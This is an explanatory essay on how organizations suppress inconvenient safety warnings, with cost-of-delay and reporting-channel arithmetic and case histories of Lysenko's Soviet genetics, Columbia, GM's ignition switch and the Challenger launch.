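# How organizations suppress inconvenient safety findings, and the structures that resist it

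## How a warning moves through an organization, and where it can be stopped

Organizations that build or run hazardous things, such as car makers, space agencies, drug companies and AI developers, often first learn of a danger from their own staff. An engineer sees a part fail in a test, or a researcher finds unexpected injuries in a survey. A safety finding is evidence of this kind, from a test, a study or experience, that a product, plan or policy may cause serious harm. Suppression means preventing a safety finding from being produced, recorded, brought to a decision-maker, properly weighed or made public, for reasons other than its quality. It differs from overruling, in which a decision-maker hears and weighs a warning, then decides against it.

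Organizations outside computing have long suppressed inconvenient findings. In the Soviet Union, political authorities settled a question in genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko. Before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, managers treated doubt about its safety as a reason to proceed. Drug companies have left unfavourable trial results unpublished. AI companies now face a similar problem, because many of the people who test a model for dangerous behaviour work for the company that wants to release it.

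### The five stages

Five things have to happen for a hazard to become public knowledge: someone looks for it, someone records what they find, someone passes the finding up the organization, a decision-maker weighs it, and outsiders learn of it. A failure at any stage can leave the hazard in place. Failures at the early stages are harder to find afterwards because they leave few records.

Managers can stop a finding most easily by not looking for it. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers and managers asked three times for images of the wing in orbit and got none, and the shuttle broke up on re-entry with its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) counted at least eight further missed opportunities to discover the damage. More recently, Sattizahn (2025) made a similar allegation about Meta,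 the owner of Facebook. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, he told a US Senate subcommittee that his research for the company had found psychological harm among users of its virtual-reality headsets. He alleges that Meta then removed the questions about such harm because it thought the answers too "risky" to know. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office describes a "Social Issues Protocol" at Meta that put research on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders through extra review in advance.

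Researchers may also decide on their own not to investigate. Delborne (2016), in *Suppression and dissent in science*, calls this a chilling effect and cites Joanna Kempner's interviews with thirty National Institutes of Health scientists affected by a political attack on federally funded research. Afterwards, half removed controversial words from their proposals, and about a quarter avoided controversial topics altogether.

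A small omission when a warning is recorded can do great damage. General Motors took about a decade to recall the Chevrolet Cobalt and other cars whose ignition switch could slip to the "accessory" position while the car was moving, stalling it and disabling its airbags. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM asked to explain the delay, told senators in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that an engineer approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why cars with apparently identical switches had such different accident records before and after the 2008 model year. Writing habits at GM made things worse. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes a passage of the Valukas report about employees who took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers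 did not want any. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation in which staff were told to write "issue, condition, matter" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect".

The third stage is passing the finding up. During Columbia's flight, two engineers worried about damage near the landing gear and used their own contacts to get simulator runs of a landing with that damage. Their concern never reached the managers who controlled the mission. Members of the team analysing the foam strike told CAIB that they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed a contrary view.

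A finding that reaches decision-makers may still be misjudged. GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not classify them as a safety issue, because those investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail too. Committees therefore debated whether each possible fix was worth its cost. On Columbia, the problem was the burden of proof. NASA normally required proof that a situation was safe, but in this case, the board found, engineers had to prove that it was unsafe before managers would seek images, and they needed the images to prove it.

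Disclosure is the last stage, and GM was also slow to disclose. By 2011 its staff knew of a pattern of airbag failures in Cobalts, and its outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages. They did not understand the cause until 2013, when an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them. GM took another ten months to order the recall.

The evidence behind these examples varies in strength. CAIB was a formal accident investigation, and its report prints the emails and log entries it relies on. GM commissioned the Valukas inquiry, which calls for some caution, but Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and checked their accounts against the documents. The claims about Meta remain allegations. The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports the wider charge that company lawyers screened, edited and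 sometimes vetoed safety research, but it draws on the same group of current and former employees. Meta rejects their account. In written answers to senators, Sattizahn (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson calling the disclosures "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and replies that six researchers gave sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

### Telling suppression from overruling, disagreement and false alarms

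Organizations reject warnings every day, mostly for reasons other than suppression. Two competent people may read the same data differently and remain in honest scientific disagreement. Someone may check an alarm and find that the instrument was faulty. Or everyone may accept the evidence, but the person in charge may overrule the warning because they judge the risk worth taking.

Whether a warning was suppressed or fairly rejected does not depend on whether it later proves right. Delborne treats suppression as a breach of the norms of scientific conduct and stresses that suppressed work may still be wrong. His example is research on the paranormal, whose proponents faced double standards over publication and funding, which is not a reason to believe their results. A manager can also give a warning a full and fair hearing, decide against it, and be mistaken.

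Motive is not much more help. Martin (2020), in *Has Squier been treated fairly?*, points out that people who act against a dissenter usually believe they are justified, so definitive evidence of suppression is rarely available. An outsider can check procedure instead, and four questions cover most of it.

- Did anyone record the finding, in words that a later reader would recognise as a warning?
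- Who weighed it, and did that person have both the competence to judge it and some independence from the schedule or the sales target?
- Did the decision-maker give reasons that the person who raised the warning could answer?
- Did the dissenter suffer for it? Harm to an employee for raising a concern, such as dismissal or exclusion, is retaliation.

The last question is the hardest, because an employer can nearly always point to some fault in the person it has punished. Martin uses five indicators: whether others with the same fault escaped punishment, whether the action followed soon after the dissent, whether the accusers held much more power, whether they complained to an employer or regulator without first approaching the person, and whether they were willing to discuss the issue. He finds the first, the double standard, the most reliable. His example is Waney Squier, a British medical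 specialist who appeared before the General Medical Council after giving evidence for the defence in shaken-baby trials. The charges against her included straying outside her expertise. By her account, experts who supported the mainstream view had done the same and drew no criticism. Martin relies mainly on her account, and he concludes only that the evidence is compatible with unfair treatment.

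Columbia gives a mixed result on the four questions. The foam strike was in the logs from the second day of the flight, but the managers who assessed it consulted only one tile expert, who shared their view, and their reasons never reached the engineers. CAIB describes a fear of ridicule but no punishment, and it concludes that managers put up barriers "unknowingly". Even so, part of the episode meets the definition of suppression. Managers treated the analysts' request for images as non-critical because it came through the engineering directorate rather than the mission's own chain of command, which had no bearing on the quality of the evidence behind it. At GM, judging by the testimony, the engineers of 2004 and 2005 made a serious misjudgement in good faith. The unchanged part number is harder to attribute to good faith, particularly since the engineer responsible later told GM's investigators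 that he had never changed the switch.

### When a warning should cause delay

A warning should cause delay when the expected harm from going ahead exceeds the cost of waiting. Let p be the probability that going ahead leads to a harm which a delay would have prevented, L the size of that loss, and C the cost of the delay. The rule is to delay if

p × L > C, or equivalently if p > C/L.

Forecasters know C/L as the cost-loss ratio, and Stephenson uses it in a 2025 study of early warnings for severe events.

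Suppose a tester estimates a 2% chance that a new product has a fault that would do $500 million of damage, and that finding and fixing the fault would cause a delay costing $4 million. The expected harm is 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so the company should wait. The break-even probability is 4/500, or 0.8%. If the tester had estimated 0.5%, the expected harm would have been $2.5 million, and a manager would have been right to overrule the tester and release the product on time.

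If the company pays the whole cost of delay but only a tenth of the damage, with customers and the public bearing the rest, its expected loss from going ahead is 0.02 × $50 million = $1 million. That is less than the $4 million cost of delay, so it releases. Its break-even probability has risen from 0.8% to 8%. When the probability of harm is between those two figures, delay would benefit society as a whole but lose the company money, even if everyone agrees on the evidence. Conversely, an official who would be blamed for an accident but bears none of the cost of delay has reason to delay on almost any warning.

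A burden of proof sets a threshold for p, the probability of a fault. If testers must show that a fault is more likely than not, p has to exceed 50%, and the company in this example would accept up to $250 million of expected harm to save $4 million. Requiring proof of safety would block every release if taken literally, because nobody can reduce p to zero. To be usable, the rule must instead require showing that p is below a stated figure.

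Often nobody knows p well, but the company can investigate before deciding whether to delay or release. Suppose a $0.5 million test would show for certain whether the fault exists. Testing first, and delaying only if the fault is there, costs on average $0.5 million + 0.02 × $4 million = $0.58 million. That is far less than the $4 million for delay or the $10 million for release. It is also less than the $1 million the company expects to lose from release if it bears only a tenth of the damage, so even a selfish company should run the test.

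One reason a company might avoid looking is that a documented fault can bring lawsuits, lost sales or punitive damages of the kind GM's lawyers warned about. In the example, the company does better for itself by not running the test if a positive result would cost it more than about $21 million on top of the delay. Sattizahn alleged that Meta found certain answers too risky to know, which would be a similar calculation.

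The rule gives the lowest average cost over many similar decisions, but an organization that one bad outcome would destroy can't rely on an average. Stephenson calculates the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value. Where a single loss would be ruinous or irreversible, there is a case for delaying even at probabilities below C/L.

### Four managers and a second route

All of this assumes that the warning reaches the person who decides. Suppose it has to go through four managers in turn, and each passes it on with probability 0.8 (again an illustrative figure). It then arrives with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so most warnings are lost even though no single manager is especially obstructive.

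A reporting channel gives staff a defined route, sometimes anonymous, for raising a concern outside their line of management. If the organization adds one with a single step, which also passes the warning on with probability 0.8, the warning fails to arrive only if both routes fail. The chance of that is 0.59 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the warning arrives 88% of the time.

The arithmetic comes from *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985), which studies how firms choose projects. If each of n levels must approve a project and each does so with probability p, the project is approved with probability p^n. With m such chains side by side, any one of which is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − p^n)^m. The people in the model sometimes judge wrongly and can tell one another only yes or no, but none of them acts in bad faith. The paper also shows that parallel routes accept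 more bad projects, although long chains reject more good ones.

In the case of warnings, false alarms take the place of bad projects. Suppose each person passes on a false alarm with probability 0.3, and 10 of every 100 warnings are true. The four-manager chain delivers about 4 true warnings and 1 false one. With the direct channel added, the decision-maker receives about 9 true warnings and 28 false ones. About a quarter of the warnings that arrive are then true, whereas in the earlier example a delay was justified when a warning had only a 0.8% chance of being true. A busy executive may still well think the added channel makes the service worse, because it brings so many more false alarms. But an executive who relies on the chain alone sees five warnings, most of them true, and has no way of knowing that six more true ones were lost on the way.

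The 88% also depends on the two routes failing independently. If the engineer is too frightened to use either route in three cases out of ten, the figure drops to 0.7 × 0.88, or 62%. It also drops if one person can block both routes. The three requests for images of Columbia's wing went through three different pairs of people, and on the seventh day of the flight a manager, Wayne Hale, called the Defense Department directly. Its staff had begun to identify suitable cameras when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the work stopped.

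## Soviet genetics under Lysenko, where political authority settled a scientific question

Trofim Lysenko (1898–1976) was a Soviet agronomist who dominated his country's biology and farm science for nearly thirty years. In 1948, with Stalin's backing, he drove genetics out of Soviet universities and most laboratories. Plant breeders warned about his methods in newspapers and at public meetings, but officials backed him anyway. The first failure was in how decision-makers weighed the evidence. Gathering evidence became hard only later, after geneticists had lost their posts.

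### What Lysenko promised

Winter wheat, which farmers sow in autumn, needs a spell of cold before it will flower. In the late 1920s, at a breeding station in Azerbaijan, Lysenko studied vernalization, which supplies the cold artificially by chilling the seed before spring sowing. The effect is real. According to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), researchers in the United States, Russia and Germany had already studied it and had seen no rise in yields. Lysenko claimed that the treatment would raise yields greatly and alter the plant's heredity, so that a winter variety would become a spring one and pass the change on.

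During the 1930s, Lysenko and the philosopher Isaak Prezent built these claims into a general doctrine called "Michurinist biology," after a popular fruit breeder who had recently died. They denied that genes exist and held that a plant "retrained" by its surroundings passes the resulting changes to its offspring. This idea, the inheritance of acquired characteristics, is usually associated with the French naturalist Lamarck. Geneticists held that genes on the chromosomes carry heredity and that growing conditions do not change those genes in a chosen direction. To improve a crop, they crossed plants and selected among the offspring.

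Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, while Lysenko promised them in two or three. Officials had strong reasons to prefer the shorter figure. From the late 1920s the state had forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain, and about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Lysenko was also a peasant's son at a time when the Party wanted to replace the old educated class. In a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov (2017), *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*, Lukas Joos traces Lysenko's early fame to officials at the Ukrainian agriculture ministry, who had motives of their own for promoting him. In Joos's account, the newspapers mostly repeated the ministry's views.

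### Questionnaires, trials and debates

In November 1929 four specialists wrote in the Soviet agricultural newspaper that vernalization looked promising and needed comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely. The authorities ignored them and in 1931 ordered the immediate use of vernalization.

Lysenko's evidence for higher yields came largely from questionnaires that collective farms filled in. Farm chairmen had orders to use the technique, and a chairman who reported that it had failed then risked a charge of sabotage. The answers therefore reflected what farms were willing to tell the authorities, and may have had little to do with actual yields.

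Petr Konstantinov, a plant breeder, and his colleagues compared vernalized with ordinary wheat at many experimental stations. By 1935 he had put the average gain from vernalization at about 4 kg per hectare, while Lysenko claimed about twenty times as much. Burda's *Revelations in Science*, a popular article, reports these figures but does not describe the trials' design. Ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800 kg per hectare in the late 1940s, so Konstantinov's gain was about half of one per cent of that yield and Lysenko's about ten per cent. Burda adds that farms had to sow twice the usual quantity of seed because the treatment damaged so many grains. A hectare of wheat normally takes 100 kg of seed or more, so the extra seed could have cancelled even the gain that Lysenko claimed.

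The result did not slow adoption. The area under vernalized crops grew from 2.1 million hectares in 1935 to 14 million in 1940, again by Burda's figures. Lysenko blamed his failures on enemies of his work, an explanation that suited Stalin, who had already begun his policies of terror.

Lysenko's critics then tried open debate. In December 1936 the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, which ran the state's farm research, held a week-long session on "issues of genetics". Konstantinov, Nikolai Vavilov (the country's leading plant scientist) and Hermann Muller (an American geneticist working in Moscow) examined Lysenko's theory and experimental techniques in detail. Lysenko's side replied that genetics was "foreign", "fascist" and "practically useless". Geneticists answered partly on ideological grounds too, arguing that their science was materialist and therefore compatible with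 Marxism.

According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, geneticists came out of the week with more research money but less standing with the officials who protected them. The Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, postponed an international genetics congress due in Moscow the next summer. In 1938 Lysenko became president of the academy, which put him in charge of the body best placed to test his own disputed methods. Party philosophers judged a second debate in October 1939. They rebuked Lysenko for using his office against opponents but endorsed his view that genetics was impractical. These judges lacked both the training to assess a wheat trial and independence from the Party.

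### Vavilov's arrest

By then the secret police had arrested many of the people who might have stopped Lysenko. Between 1936 and 1938, the state shot 12 of the agricultural academy's 52 full members, including one of its presidents, on false charges.

Nikolai Vavilov was the first president of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences and had travelled to about fifty countries to collect seeds for breeding. He helped Lysenko at first, because chilling seeds could make plants from different climates flower at the same time, allowing breeders to cross them. Later he opposed Lysenko. In June 1939 Lysenko and his ally Isaak Prezent complained to Molotov, the head of government, that Vavilov's public remarks were anti-Soviet and that he "makes every effort to give the impression of science being persecuted". Saying that science was being suppressed had itself become an offence. The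 police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and a court sentenced him to death the next year. The authorities commuted the sentence to twenty years in the camps, but he died of starvation in prison in January 1943.

Borinskaya and colleagues hold that the complaint prompted Vavilov's arrest, although the arrest came about a year later. Lysenko then took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics, and an ally of Lysenko took over Vavilov's plant institute in Leningrad. At the plant institute alone, at least ten leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and twelve more spent years in prison or exile.

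### The session of August 1948

Some geneticists survived, kept their jobs, and regained influence after the war. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, the young head of the science section in the Party's propaganda department, told a meeting of Party lecturers that Lysenko had done harm by suppressing other approaches. He stressed that this was his personal opinion. Lysenko secretly listened to the speech, complained to Stalin, and offered to resign.

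Stalin had already sided with Lysenko by October 1947, when he wrote to him that "Michurin's concept is the sole concept that is scientific". Another famine had just killed about two million people, and Lysenko was promising large harvests from a branching wheat whose seed Stalin had personally given him. He spoke of 15,000 kg per hectare, roughly twenty times the usual yield.

In July 1948 the Politburo approved the appointment of a group of Lysenko's supporters to the agricultural academy and authorised him to report there on the state of biology. Medvedev's *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003) describes Lysenko and Georgy Malenkov, one of Stalin's closest deputies, arriving at the Kremlin late on 27 July to get the draft approved. Stalin edited the text himself. Kirill Rossianov, who examined the changes in *Editing Nature* (1993), found that Stalin had cut much of the talk of "bourgeois" biology.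 Stalin also questioned Lysenko's claim that every science is class-based, asking in the margin whether this included mathematics. His changes made the report sound less like a political tract and more like a scientific judgement, and biologists could not know that he had made them.

The session opened on 31 July before about 700 people. Most of Lysenko's opponents outside the academy had not heard of it. The geneticist Iosif Rapoport found out by chance and had trouble getting into the building. Of 56 speakers, eight defended genetics or the freedom to pursue it. Some still believed that the Party would leave a scientific matter to scientists. On the last day, 7 August, Lysenko disclosed that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report. Three of the eight recanted at once and others followed. Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him.

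Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, suggests that Lysenko waited a week to announce the Central Committee's approval of his report because he first had to prove he could command a majority, as at a Party congress, where a vote ended an argument for good. Borinskaya and colleagues consider the result certain from the start. These views are fairly close, since the membership was packed with Lysenko's supporters and his opponents were absent, so winning a majority was not much of a test.

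Administrative orders came within days. On 23 August the minister of higher education told universities to dismiss everyone who had actively fought "Michurinists" and to rebuild their teaching around the new doctrine. That autumn 127 teachers lost their posts, including 66 professors. The geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, put the number dismissed or demoted at several thousand. Officials withdrew and destroyed textbooks. Laboratories lost their mutant strains in the purge, and breeding them again would have taken years. Konstantinov, whose trials had shown such a small gain, also lost his job.

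Some genetic research survived the ban. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had bred a high-yield, rust-resistant wheat by genetic methods. He told the session that his work rested on Michurinist biology, and he went on breeding. The tactic saved useful research but left a false record that credited Lysenko's doctrine with results that contradicted it.

### How it ended

Stalin also learned of Lysenko's failures. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, finds harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in Stalin's last years. In 1952 a botanical journal attacked his views on species. Stalin died in March 1953. His successor, Nikita Khrushchev, also wanted bigger harvests, and Lysenko again promised to deliver them.

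In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the Party leadership to end Lysenko's domination of biology. Three biologists wrote it, but the most influential signatures were probably those of the physicists, who included heads of the nuclear and space programmes. Khrushchev called the letter outrageous, but Lysenko still lost the presidency of the agricultural academy. He stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser and kept an experimental farm at Gorki Leninskie, outside Moscow, where he was trying to raise the fat content of milk.

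Lysenko lost his political protection when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev in October 1964. The Academy of Sciences then sent a commission to examine the crop and cattle records at his farm. The commission reported in 1965 that the records did not support his published results and that milk yields in his herd had fallen. The inspection required the authority to examine those records, but no new science. Lysenko's followers still kept many posts in agricultural colleges, and a tacit ban on criticising him lasted until the mid-1980s.

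### What historians dispute

Historians mostly agree on the events but disagree about what drove them. David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), and the Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev both stress power and failed agriculture. In their accounts, leaders who had wrecked the farms wanted a quick remedy and could silence anyone who doubted it. Medvedev circulated his history in manuscript in the Soviet Union while Lysenko was still powerful, at risk to himself.

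In Nikolai Krementsov's account, both camps of scientists sought patrons in the Party and learned to argue in its language. Lysenko's opponents started the debates of 1936 and 1939. In 1945 the geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who had influence inside the Party apparatus, asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko. His colleagues published more than a dozen critical articles and reviews, which made an impression on Soviet officials. After the Cold War began, these foreign friendships came to be seen as a sign of disloyalty.

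Krementsov's approach explains the timing well, particularly why geneticists gained in 1945 and lost in 1947, but it explains less well why the consequences of losing were so unequal. Vavilov died in prison, whereas Lysenko remained free after he lost and died in 1976. That difference is hard to explain without the emphasis on power.

Kojevnikov questions how typical the case was, pointing out that the Party claimed five great ideological successes in scholarship between 1947 and 1951 and that only biology was a clear disaster. In linguistics, Stalin intervened in 1950 against a Soviet theory and in favour of the comparative method that linguists abroad accepted. The conclusion was better than in biology, but a politician had still imposed it. Nils Roll-Hansen gives more weight to Lysenko's early science. According to *Why dogma into science won't go*, a Times Higher Education review of his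 book, Lysenko's work on vernalization held enough promise to outweigh his obvious personal faults.

A few recent Russian authors go much further and defend Lysenko outright. Lev Zhivotovsky's *Unknown Lysenko* (2014) presents him as a founder of plant developmental biology. Borinskaya and colleagues accuse Zhivotovsky of ignoring facts and distorting quotations. The record clearly supports them on the treatment of Vavilov and Konstantinov.

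### Crop losses and famine

Collectivization, grain seizures and drought caused the Soviet famine of 1932–33. Lysenko, whom popular accounts often blame for mass famine, was still a regional researcher then, and the famine helped advance his career. He was powerful by the time of the 1946–47 famine, but nobody seems to have worked out what share of those deaths, if any, his methods caused.

There is better evidence that Lysenko damaged farming. Vernalization used labour and seed and lowered germination, and his allies displaced breeders whose varieties farmers were already sowing on millions of hectares. No reliable figure exists for the total loss. Soviet wheat yields fell further behind Europe's between the 1950s and the 1970s, but collective farming had many other faults, and the gap widened mostly as his influence was ending. Offord reports in *Stamping Out Science, 1948* a widely held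 view that his advice to plant seeds close together, which Mao's government adopted, contributed to China's famine of 1959–61. The famine also had other causes.

### Where a company differs

Parts of this history could happen in any organization, including one with no secret police. Officials ordered a technique into use before testing it, relied on reports from people who had reason to please them, and let the technique's inventor run the institution that should have judged it.

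The rest of the Soviet case is a poor guide to companies. An employer can dismiss a researcher but cannot imprison or shoot one, and fear of prison or execution silences people more thoroughly than office politics can. Soviet biologists also had nowhere else to go, because the state owned every university, journal and institute and controlled the borders. Someone who resigns from a car maker or an AI developer can usually work for a competitor, or take what they know to a regulator or a court.

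Rival institutions gave scientists some protection even in the Soviet Union, in the few places they existed. Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's brother and a physicist, was president of the separate Academy of Sciences in 1948. He publicly endorsed Lysenko, though he wrote in his diary that it was all "so sad and shameful". In return for the endorsement, he got to conduct the purge of his own academy, which lost fewer people than the universities did. Physicists had escaped a purge of their own field, and in 1956 and 1957, while Lysenko still advised Khrushchev, their institutes took in new genetics laboratories.

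## The Challenger launch, where doubt was counted in favour of proceeding

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in its right-hand booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had spent the previous evening arguing for a delay because they feared cold would stop the rubber seals in those joints from working. Unlike Lysenko's critics, they had a review system meant for raising such warnings, and nobody threatened them with arrest. They lost the argument largely because the managers they had to persuade wanted proof that the seals would fail.

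### The joint

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, each made of four stacked steel casings. Workers at the launch site connected the casings at three "field joints". At each joint, the rim of one casing fitted into a slot in the next, and two thin rubber O-rings running round the booster closed the gap. Putty on the inside shielded the rings from the burning fuel. At ignition, rising pressure would push the first ring, the primary, into the gap and seal it within a fraction of a second. The secondary ring was a back-up. A separate joint, also with two rings, connected the booster to its nozzle.

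In 1977 Thiokol pumped water into a casing at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The joint bent open, though the designers had expected it to close. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, disagreed. He called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and drafted two memos, signed by his branch chief in 1978 and 1979, warning that the seals were inadequate. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found no reply to the memos and no sign that Thiokol received copies.

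By the end of 1982, further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had bent. They moved the joint from "Criticality 1R", for parts with a back-up, to "Criticality 1", for parts whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a back-up, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983 and flights continued. Several managers still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol went on listing the joint as 1R for years.

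### How damage became acceptable

The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the next flight. Two more rings came back eroded in February 1984. Thiokol then calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches, and found that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure in the laboratory. Marshall's problem-tracking system recorded that the erosion was therefore "not a constraint to future launches". This left a margin of about 5%, based on a calculation about a process neither organization fully understood.

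Once managers had accepted a limit, they treated damage within it as normal. In January 1985 a shuttle flew after exceptionally cold nights in Florida, with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F (12°C). Hot gas got past two primary O-rings in the field joints before they sealed, which engineers call blow-by, and blackened the grease behind them. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". One level of review received an 18-page briefing, but by the time the matter reached headquarters, the briefing was a single page that did not mention temperature.

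On a flight in April 1985, the primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring eroded too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal requirement to resolve or explain a problem before flying again. He then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. He attributed the failure to a pre-flight leak check that had used too little pressure, so the putty had hidden a badly seated ring. Marshall raised the pressure, although both organizations knew that higher test pressures blew holes in the putty, through which gas could reach the rings. The share of flights with nozzle-ring damage had risen from 12% to 56% after one pressure increase, and it reached 88% after another.

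The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly as normal because no disaster has yet followed. The physicist Richard Feynman attacked the reasoning behind it in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. Officials had claimed a "safety factor of three" because the worst erosion on the cold flight went only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman argued that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, because the beam should not crack at all.

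### Boisjoly's memo

Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, suspected that cold was the cause as soon as he saw the black grease from the January 1985 flight. His colleague Arnold Thompson tested the idea by squeezing a piece of O-ring between two metal plates and then moving the plates slightly apart, to mimic how the joint opened at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. In a real booster, the ring had well under a second to seal, although gas pressure helped push it into place.

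On 31 July 1985, after learning of the failed nozzle seal, Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering. He said the company had been wrong to keep flying without fear of failure while it looked for a better design. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, success or failure would be "a jump ball", and failure would mean loss of life. He asked for a full-time team to fix the joint and warned that otherwise the company risked losing a flight and the launch pad with it.

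Lund announced a task force in August, but it got little support. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the rocket's ignition system, opened a report with the word "HELP!" and complained that only eight to ten engineers were committed to the work. *Roger Boisjoly*, by Patel and Sarin, gives Boisjoly's own account of these months, including a request that he play down the urgency of the problem.

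On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall presented every known case of erosion to NASA headquarters and called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical". They also advised that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought the history of erosion alone should have led headquarters to stop flights until the joint was fixed.

### The evening of 27 January

On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the launch pad in Florida the next morning. Ebeling called his colleagues together in Utah, then telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative for the boosters at the launch site. McDonald asked for a full presentation to NASA and insisted that engineers, not programme managers, make the decision.

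The first call with NASA took place at 5.45 p.m. Florida time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed examining, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

The main teleconference began three hours later. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease, so the rings would seal more slowly. Someone objected that a flight in October 1985 had shown blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot from the colder flight was much blacker and covered a longer stretch of the joint. When others asked him to quantify the risk, he said he could not. Lund then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature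 at which a shuttle had flown.

Mulloy asked Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programmes, for his view, and Kilminster supported the engineers. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Some of those present recalled Mulloy asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the remark had been taken out of context. As he saw it, Thiokol was proposing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

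Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but both gave up when they saw they were not getting through. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and another vice-president, Calvin Wiggins, then made the decision among themselves. They reasoned that a ring could still seal after losing far more rubber than any field joint had yet lost, and that the second ring would be in position if the first failed. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching.

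At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a new recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald refused to sign it. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. Mulloy later testified that he knew of no request for McDonald's signature and that Kilminster normally signed such papers. McDonald kept arguing after the call ended, citing the cold seals, ice on the launch pad and rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

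Around 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich about the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered that issue resolved at his level. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told William Lucas, Marshall's director, about the issue, but Lucas was outside the launch chain of command. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director never heard of Thiokol's objection. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

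The Commission put the joint temperature at 31°F (−1°C) at launch, but the failed joint may have been colder. A report of the US House of Representatives (1986) gives Thiokol's later estimate of 16°F, which was lower partly because the supercold fuel in the shuttle's main tank had drawn heat out of the joint overnight.

### Who had to prove what

Thiokol was used to convincing NASA that its motors were ready to fly. Lund later testified that this was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not recognise the reversal until days later. Boisjoly remembered a colleague saying that they had been expected to show beyond a shadow of a doubt that the launch was unsafe.

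No one could have met that standard, because the most anyone could show was that cold raised the risk. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings that five of the joints held even on the day of the accident, so a claim that cold joints must fail would have been wrong about most of them.

Under the normal rule, missing data would have stopped the launch, because nobody had shown that a complete joint would seal at the forecast temperature. McDonald believed the motor was not qualified below 40°F. Mulloy replied that this limit applied to the fuel's average temperature, which a cold night would hardly change. He also cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but they had used a test device instead of an actual joint. Managers nevertheless treated the uncertainty as a weakness in Thiokol's case for delay.

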